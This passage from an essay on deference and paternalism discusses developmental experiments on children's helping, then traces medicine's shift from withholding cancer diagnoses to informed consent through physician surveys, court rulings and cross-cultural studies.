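The fourth row is based on a 2009 experiment that Martin and colleagues mention, in which 18-month-olds found another way to help someone who lacked some information. So children may start to override people's choice of means at about the same age as they start to track tastes that differ from their own. Overriding an informed wish is the only kind that appears much later, and nobody tested younger children on it in the same way.

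Paternalism appears last, but that doesn't show it is the more demanding disposition. Deliberate paternalism has to come after an understanding of the other person's wish, because nobody can knowingly override a wish they haven't noticed. This is true whether overriding the wish is a large further step or a trivial one, so the order isn't evidence for either. Teasing also requires some idea of what the other person expects or wants, and toddlers are good at it.

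The length of the gap between knowing a person's wish and overriding it is more informative than the order in which children come to do them. If the gap were years long, the step might well be hard. But its length depends on the task. It is close to zero for overruling someone's choice of means, and more than three years for withholding chocolate, which also requires more memory and foresight.

The sequence is also hard to use for comparing deferential kindness with own-standard benevolence because own-standard benevolence takes more than one form. Deliberate paternalism is one, but the 14-month-olds may have been showing a cruder one. Repacholi and Gopnik thought some of them might see crackers as desirable in themselves, instead of assuming that the experimenter shared their taste. An infant who gives her crackers because crackers are good is helping by the infant's own standard. On that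 reading, a crude own-standard benevolence comes before deference to unseen wishes, and a sophisticated version comes after it. Someone could therefore cite the crackers to argue that deference is the harder target, or the chocolate to argue that it is simple.

Giving others what one likes oneself is probably easier for an infant, because an infant knows its own tastes before it knows much about other people's. In the parents' reports, half of children are aware of their own desires at eight or nine months, about twenty months before half of them understand that others' desires differ. A mind that learned about people by reading would not learn in this order. It would read about people who love broccoli alongside people who love crackers, and it might have no tastes of its own to project onto them.

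The experiments also don't show what children will care about once they have all these skills. Of the 20 five-year-olds who could send fruit snacks instead of harmful chocolate, 15 overruled Benjamin and five sent him the chocolate he had asked for. Nearly all 20 remembered his request, and all those asked about his mother's warning remembered it. The five who sent the chocolate may have cared more about his wish or less about his stomach, but nothing suggests that they had reached a different stage of development.

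## How medicine moved from physicians' judgment to informed consent

In 1961, most doctors at a Chicago hospital kept the word "cancer" from their patients because they thought hearing it would do harm. Their reason was similar to that of the five-year-olds who kept chocolate from a child it would make sick. Sixteen years later, nearly all the doctors who answered the same questionnaire elsewhere preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Medicine is a useful case because doctors mostly mean well, and they changed their norm while still knowing far more about illness than their patients.

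The older norm of withholding information from patients had ancient roots. A Hippocratic text recommends "concealing most things from the patient while you are attending to him". *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), the report of an American presidential commission on medical ethics, quotes this advice as an early sign that doctors doubted patients' ability to decide. *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine*, by Sisk, Frankel and colleagues, describes intentional withholding as the accepted norm for most of American history.

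### What doctors told cancer patients

In Donald Oken's 1961 survey at Michael Reese Hospital, 90% of the 219 doctors said they generally didn't tell cancer patients their diagnosis, according to *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*. Those who did often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy", CancerNetwork reports. The doctors said experience had taught them to keep quiet, but their other answers pointed to personal and emotional reasons that came before that experience.

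Experience was a poor guide, because doctors who never told patients their diagnosis never saw how informed patients coped. One doctor in that period described a man who seemed healthy until he learned he had cancer, then lost interest in life, declined rapidly and died. But he might have declined just as fast without knowing.

The public favored more openness than doctors did. When pollsters asked Americans whether a person with cancer should be told, 63% gave a clear yes in 1948, 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962. About two in five did not, so a doctor who told nobody was giving many patients what they wanted, but without finding out which patients those were.

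For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital in 1977. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Doctors who favored telling may have been more likely to reply, and habits at this hospital may have differed from those at Oken's. But even if everyone who didn't reply had opposed telling, about 37% of the 699 would have favored it, compared with 10% in Oken's survey.

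These doctors also said that clinical experience was the main influence on their policy, although they gave more credit than Oken's doctors to medical school and hospital training. The two groups had apparently drawn opposite lessons from experience. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction" instead of properly designed studies.

The change was less complete than the 97% suggests. For *Making Health Care Decisions*, pollsters interviewed 800 doctors and 1,250 other adults. Almost all the doctors (98%) said they always or usually discussed the diagnosis and prognosis, but only 78% of the public said their doctors did. 85% of the public said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had left if they had a cancer that usually kills within a year. Only 13% of the doctors said they would give a patient with advanced lung cancer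 the plain statistics. Another 33% said they would tell him they couldn't predict how long he would live, but stress that it might be a substantial time.

### What the courts required

English and American law required a patient's consent long before it required doctors to explain much. The law of battery forbids touching people without their agreement, even with good intentions, so a surgeon needed permission to operate, but he could get it by saying little more than the name of the operation.

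In *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every mentally competent adult is entitled to decide "what shall be done with his own body", so that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. The patient lost the case, which didn't concern what a patient needs to know before agreeing.

A California court introduced the phrase "informed consent" in *Salgo* (1957), a case brought by a man whose legs were paralyzed after a test on his aorta. The court required doctors to disclose the facts a patient needs to consent intelligently, but left them some discretion in discussing risks. Three years later, in a case about a woman's injuries from radiation treatment for breast cancer, the Kansas Supreme Court declared that "a man is the master of his own body" (quoted in *Informed consent and the family physician*, 1981). Yet the Kansas court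 judged a doctor's disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed. Under a rule like that, a doctor can meet the standard by saying nothing if nearly all other doctors do the same.

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) changed this in the District of Columbia. A young man became paralyzed after an operation on his back. His surgeon, who put the risk at about 1%, hadn't told him about it and testified that doing so might deter patients from surgery they needed. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. Doctors could still withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. But the court ruled out the central case of paternalism, in which a doctor withholds information merely because the patient might then refuse treatment.

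The British Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her because she believed that women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought wasn't in their interests. The baby's shoulders did become stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

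The second half of that test matters for deference because a patient with an unusual fear or religious belief may care about something that an average patient would ignore. American courts mostly asked what a reasonable patient would have decided, partly because hindsight can distort an injured patient's account of what she would have chosen. *Making Health Care Decisions* points out that this rule fails to protect a patient who would have decided differently.

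The law also moved backward at times. In the mid-1970s, some American legislatures adopted the older standard of professional custom, usually at the urging of medical societies. By 1982, 26 states judged disclosure by what doctors customarily said, and only nine by what patients needed to know. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale and wrote *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984), thought even the courts had asked for too little. He argued that they had given doctors a duty to warn, which reinforced the habit of "talking at and not with patients".

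### Why doctors changed

According to *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, the causes of medical paternalism's decline are notoriously hard to identify. Research scandals are the most dramatic candidate. After Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent essential in research. In 1972, American newspapers reported that government doctors had spent forty years observing Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, while deceiving them about their illness and leaving them without proper treatment. But none of the leading court decisions on consent to treatment cited the Nuremberg Code or any other research code, and *Canterbury* came two months before the newspapers reported on Tuskegee. The scandals probably changed research more than they changed what doctors told cancer patients, though they may have made the public trust doctors less.

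Few patients sued over consent. By 1971, American appeal courts had decided only 90 cases in which consent was a major issue, and in a survey of malpractice claims from 1975 and 1976, consent came up in 3%. The courts also dealt mostly with the risks of procedures, while Oken and Novack asked about disclosing the diagnosis. Still, doctors may have feared lawsuits more than the risk warranted, and it is hard to get informed consent to chemotherapy from a patient who doesn't know she has cancer.

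That difficulty grew as treatments improved. When medicine had little to offer, a doctor could keep a patient uninformed with little practical trouble. Once there were several treatments, with different side effects and chances of success, the best one depended partly on how the patient wanted to live. *In the Literature* (1999) raises the question of how women who haven't been told they have breast cancer could help choose between mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery.

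This complicates the idea that benefactors defer less as they become more capable. Doctors could do far more for patients in 1977 than in 1900, and they told patients more. Better medicine gave doctors more knowledge, but it also created choices that the facts couldn't settle. Doctors had also shown a kind of deference when they could do less. Surgeons who operated without antiseptics often respected patients' wishes because the operations were so dangerous and because forcing treatment on people who resisted was impractical.

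Americans had also begun to claim more rights as voters, consumers and members of minorities, and to distrust experts and powerful institutions. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp thought that law, ethics and medicine had probably all responded to these wider concerns about liberty and equality. The order of events fits this explanation better than the idea that the profession's leaders directed the change. According to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*, the American Medical Association's code contained nothing about dealing honestly with patients until 1980, three years after Novack's survey. The explanation also fits the suggestion that people learn restraint from those who object to clumsy care.

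Informing patients may have done less harm than doctors had feared. *Making Health Care Decisions* found many anecdotes about patients who killed themselves or had heart attacks after bad news, but little documentation of such cases. Patients who received counseling before surgery needed less pain medicine and fewer days in hospital. Patients who had been told about a drug's side effects were no more likely to report them. In a study of hospital wards, patients refused some treatment about once in every 15 to 20 patient-days, usually because they had been told too little about it rather than too much.

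This research can't have persuaded many doctors directly, since Novack's respondents said they were unlikely to be swayed by research. Seeing patients cope with being told may have persuaded more of them, but almost nobody sees this under a policy of silence. Once a few doctors begin to tell patients, their colleagues can watch what happens, so the evidence against silence builds up faster as more doctors abandon it. This might partly explain why the change was so quick.

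### New values or new beliefs about harm?

Suppose a doctor thinks that knowing her diagnosis is worth 2 to a patient, because she can plan and cooperate with her treatment, but that there is a 30% chance of despair, which would cost her 20. By the doctor's reckoning, telling her is worth

2 − 0.3 × 20 = −4

and he keeps quiet. If he comes to believe that the chance of despair is only 5%, telling her is worth 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1, so he tells her. He has changed his policy without changing his values. Another doctor might go on believing in the 30% but decide that patients are entitled to know. Oken's questionnaire would record the same change of policy for both.

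If a patient seemed fragile, the first doctor would keep quiet, because he still thinks that knowing would be bad for her. The second would tell her, or at least find out whether she wanted to know.

On this test, many doctors in 1982 resembled the first. In the survey for *Making Health Care Decisions*, their most common reasons for withholding information were that the patient couldn't cope with it (34%) or couldn't understand it (28%). 61% said that when they withheld bad news, it was rarely or never because the patient had asked them to. Doctors who had graduated within the past ten years were more likely to withhold information than older doctors, which one wouldn't expect if a new generation had brought new values.

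When the pollsters asked what "informed consent" meant, 59% of doctors talked about informing patients of their condition and treatment. Only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. This is weaker evidence of how doctors behaved, since a doctor may respect patients' choices without mentioning them in a definition. But observers in hospitals also found that doctors often said little or nothing about the alternatives, made the decision themselves and went ahead.

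Doctors can also be truthful purely for the patient's good. The historian Martin Pernick found older medical traditions of telling patients the truth and seeking their consent, based on a belief that this improved most patients' health. Doctors who benefit patients by their own standards would be open whenever they thought it helped, so we can't infer from the 97% in Novack's survey how many doctors had come to defer to patients' preferences.

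Prognosis is a better test, because many doctors still think that the truth about it is harmful. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* describes a survey of 258 Chicago-area doctors who had referred patients to hospice care in 1996. Researchers asked each doctor how long a patient would probably live, and what the doctor would say if the patient insisted on an estimate. The doctors would have given their honest best guess in 37% of cases and no precise estimate in 23%. In the other 40%, they would have knowingly given a wrong estimate, usually one that was too long. One of the researchers explained that "Physicians want to give patients hope".

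That is paternalism in the full sense, since the patient has asked and the doctor knows the answer he would give. It was also harder to detect than a lie about a diagnosis, because a patient could learn from another doctor or a hospital bill that she had cancer but couldn't check her doctor's private guess. *Giving Honest Information to Patients With Advanced Cancer Maintains Hope* reports that patients keep their hope even when the news is bad. If more doctors came to believe this, they might become more honest about prognosis too, again without any change in their values.

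Values may have changed more since then. Sisk and colleagues say that medical students now learn from their first day that patients have a right to their health information. A doctor who has learned this has a reason to be honest even when he expects honesty to hurt the patient.

### Patients who would rather not decide

Some patients don't want to know their diagnosis. In *On Telling Patients the Truth*, the physician Mack Lipkin describes a philosopher with cancer who stopped him before Lipkin could give the diagnosis. The philosopher, who had watched his mother die slowly of cancer, said he wanted to know the truth, but that cancer was the one thing he couldn't take and wouldn't want to know about.

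A deferential doctor would have kept quiet, at least until the philosopher had to make a decision about treatment. But once the results arrived, the doctor couldn't have asked "Would you want to know if you had cancer?" without revealing the diagnosis. The solution is to ask every patient before doing the tests. Lipkin thought that good physicians could usually work out what a patient wanted, but this seems optimistic because even spouses often guess each other's wishes wrongly.

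Other patients want the facts but would like someone else to make the decision, or to decide how much they are told. In the 1982 survey, 45% of the public said the patient was the best judge of how much to tell a patient, and 44% said the doctor was. *Making Health Care Decisions* accepts that a patient may ask a doctor she trusts to choose for her. A doctor who then chooses is doing what she wants.

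Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, showed how much such wishes vary within one city. They asked 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, about a patient with incurable cancer.

| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | Let the patient decide about life support |
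|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African Americans | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican Americans | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean Americans | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Among Korean Americans, 57% thought the family should decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. In every group, at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family the truth. Blackhall and colleagues warn that forcing autonomy on a patient whose deepest values conflict with it may be another way of saying that the doctor knows best. They recommend asking each patient whether she wants to hear the news and make the decisions herself or would prefer her family to do so. A doctor can't infer the answer from a patient's ethnicity, since nearly half of the Korean Americans favored telling the patient.

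The questions were about patients in general, and someone may think that families should protect the sick while wanting the truth for herself. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, asked Tokyo voters about their own preferences. Among those who wanted full disclosure of their diagnosis without delay, about 70% would still go along with the doctor's discretion, and 66% with their family's decision. It is true that these people want to know, but that description leaves out their willingness to let others decide.

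A family that asks a doctor to keep bad news from a patient may not be speaking for the patient, though, and a doctor who obeys without asking the patient is deferring to the wrong person. *Breaking bad news* (Tse, Chong and Fok, 2004) reports that doctors in Hong Kong often followed the wishes of families who objected to telling the patient, while most of the public wanted the information. *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient* reports a survey from another developed Asian society, in which 61% of cancer physicians would tell a younger patient directly but only 9% would tell an older one. The most common reason for not telling was the family's wishes, which 84% chose among their top three reasons.

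Italy shows the same gap between principle and practice. *In the Literature* describes a 1991 study of 1,171 Italian women with breast cancer, only 47% of whom said they had been told they had cancer. *Physicians' attitudes to and problems with truth-telling to cancer patients* reports a survey of 675 doctors in Udine. About 45% thought that patients should always be told the diagnosis, but only 25% always told them. A 2017 Italian law gives patients the right to know about their condition. It also lets them refuse the information and name someone else to receive it, roughly as Blackhall and colleagues had recommended.

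The law has long allowed doctors to treat people in an emergency without consent. Deference to patients' preferences supports this, since most people who arrive unconscious would want treatment. For patients who lack the capacity to decide, *Making Health Care Decisions* recommends substituted judgment (choosing what the patient would have chosen) where possible, and the patient's best interests where it isn't.

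How the exception for incapacity works in practice depends on who checks for it. *Informed Consent* (1985) describes observations on surgery and cardiology wards, where the patient's competence was or might have been in question in 13 of 101 cases, and the staff paid little attention to this. If doctors check competence only when a patient refuses treatment, confused patients who agree will be treated without really consenting, and clear-headed patients who refuse will have to prove that they are competent.

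### Accident or tendency?

One could take this history as evidence that deference is contingent. Doctors in 1961 and 1977 had much the same ambitions and the same reasons to care about patients, yet they favored opposite policies. Doctors had practiced without informed consent for more than two thousand years, and it was judges who gave patients a right to material information. Some doctors then lobbied to weaken that right. If courts and protesters had been less active, American doctors might have kept withholding information from patients for decades longer.

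The speed of the change is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose each doctor prefers to tell patients only if at least half of his colleagues do. If 10% tell, the others see no reason to join them, and silence can last for centuries. If something pushes the share to 55%, the rest soon follow. A modest push could therefore cause a sudden reversal, even if the doctors' concern for patients wasn't shallow. But on this model, a push in the other direction could restore silence just as quickly.

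Doctors changed what they told patients more because patients generally expected answers than because of the courts. Most states did not adopt the *Canterbury* standard in its first decade, and consent law barely covered diagnoses.

The other reading is that societies tend toward deference as they develop. Openness has lasted in America for about half a century, and it has spread. Loge, Kaasa and colleagues (1996) found in *Attitudes toward informing the cancer patient* that 81% of 990 doctors in Norway preferred to give full information about the diagnosis. *Disclosing the Truth* (2013) describes a global trend toward giving patients more information, though silence still dominated everyday practice in various countries at the time. *Tell or hide the truth from patients?*, published in September 2025, still treats the question as open.

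Countries that copy one another, however, aren't separate evidence. Doctors read the same journals and often train abroad. Among Mexican Americans in Los Angeles, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers thought a doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. If this norm spreads by contact, twenty countries that adopt it may amount to little more than one observation.

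The same comparison suggests that telling patients their diagnosis spreads more easily than letting them decide. Similar shares of the two groups of Mexican Americans thought the patient should decide about life support (36% and 42%, a gap that chance could easily explain). A society could therefore become as open as America about diagnoses while still leaving decisions to families or doctors.

The second reading is most convincing when limited to places where patients have some power. It is harder to withhold information from people who can read about their illness, complain, sue or find another doctor, and such people have become more common in many countries. That would explain why openness has spread and lasted, without the assumption that benefactors become more deferential on their own. It would also explain why doctors remained least candid about how long a patient had to live, which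 the patient could not check.
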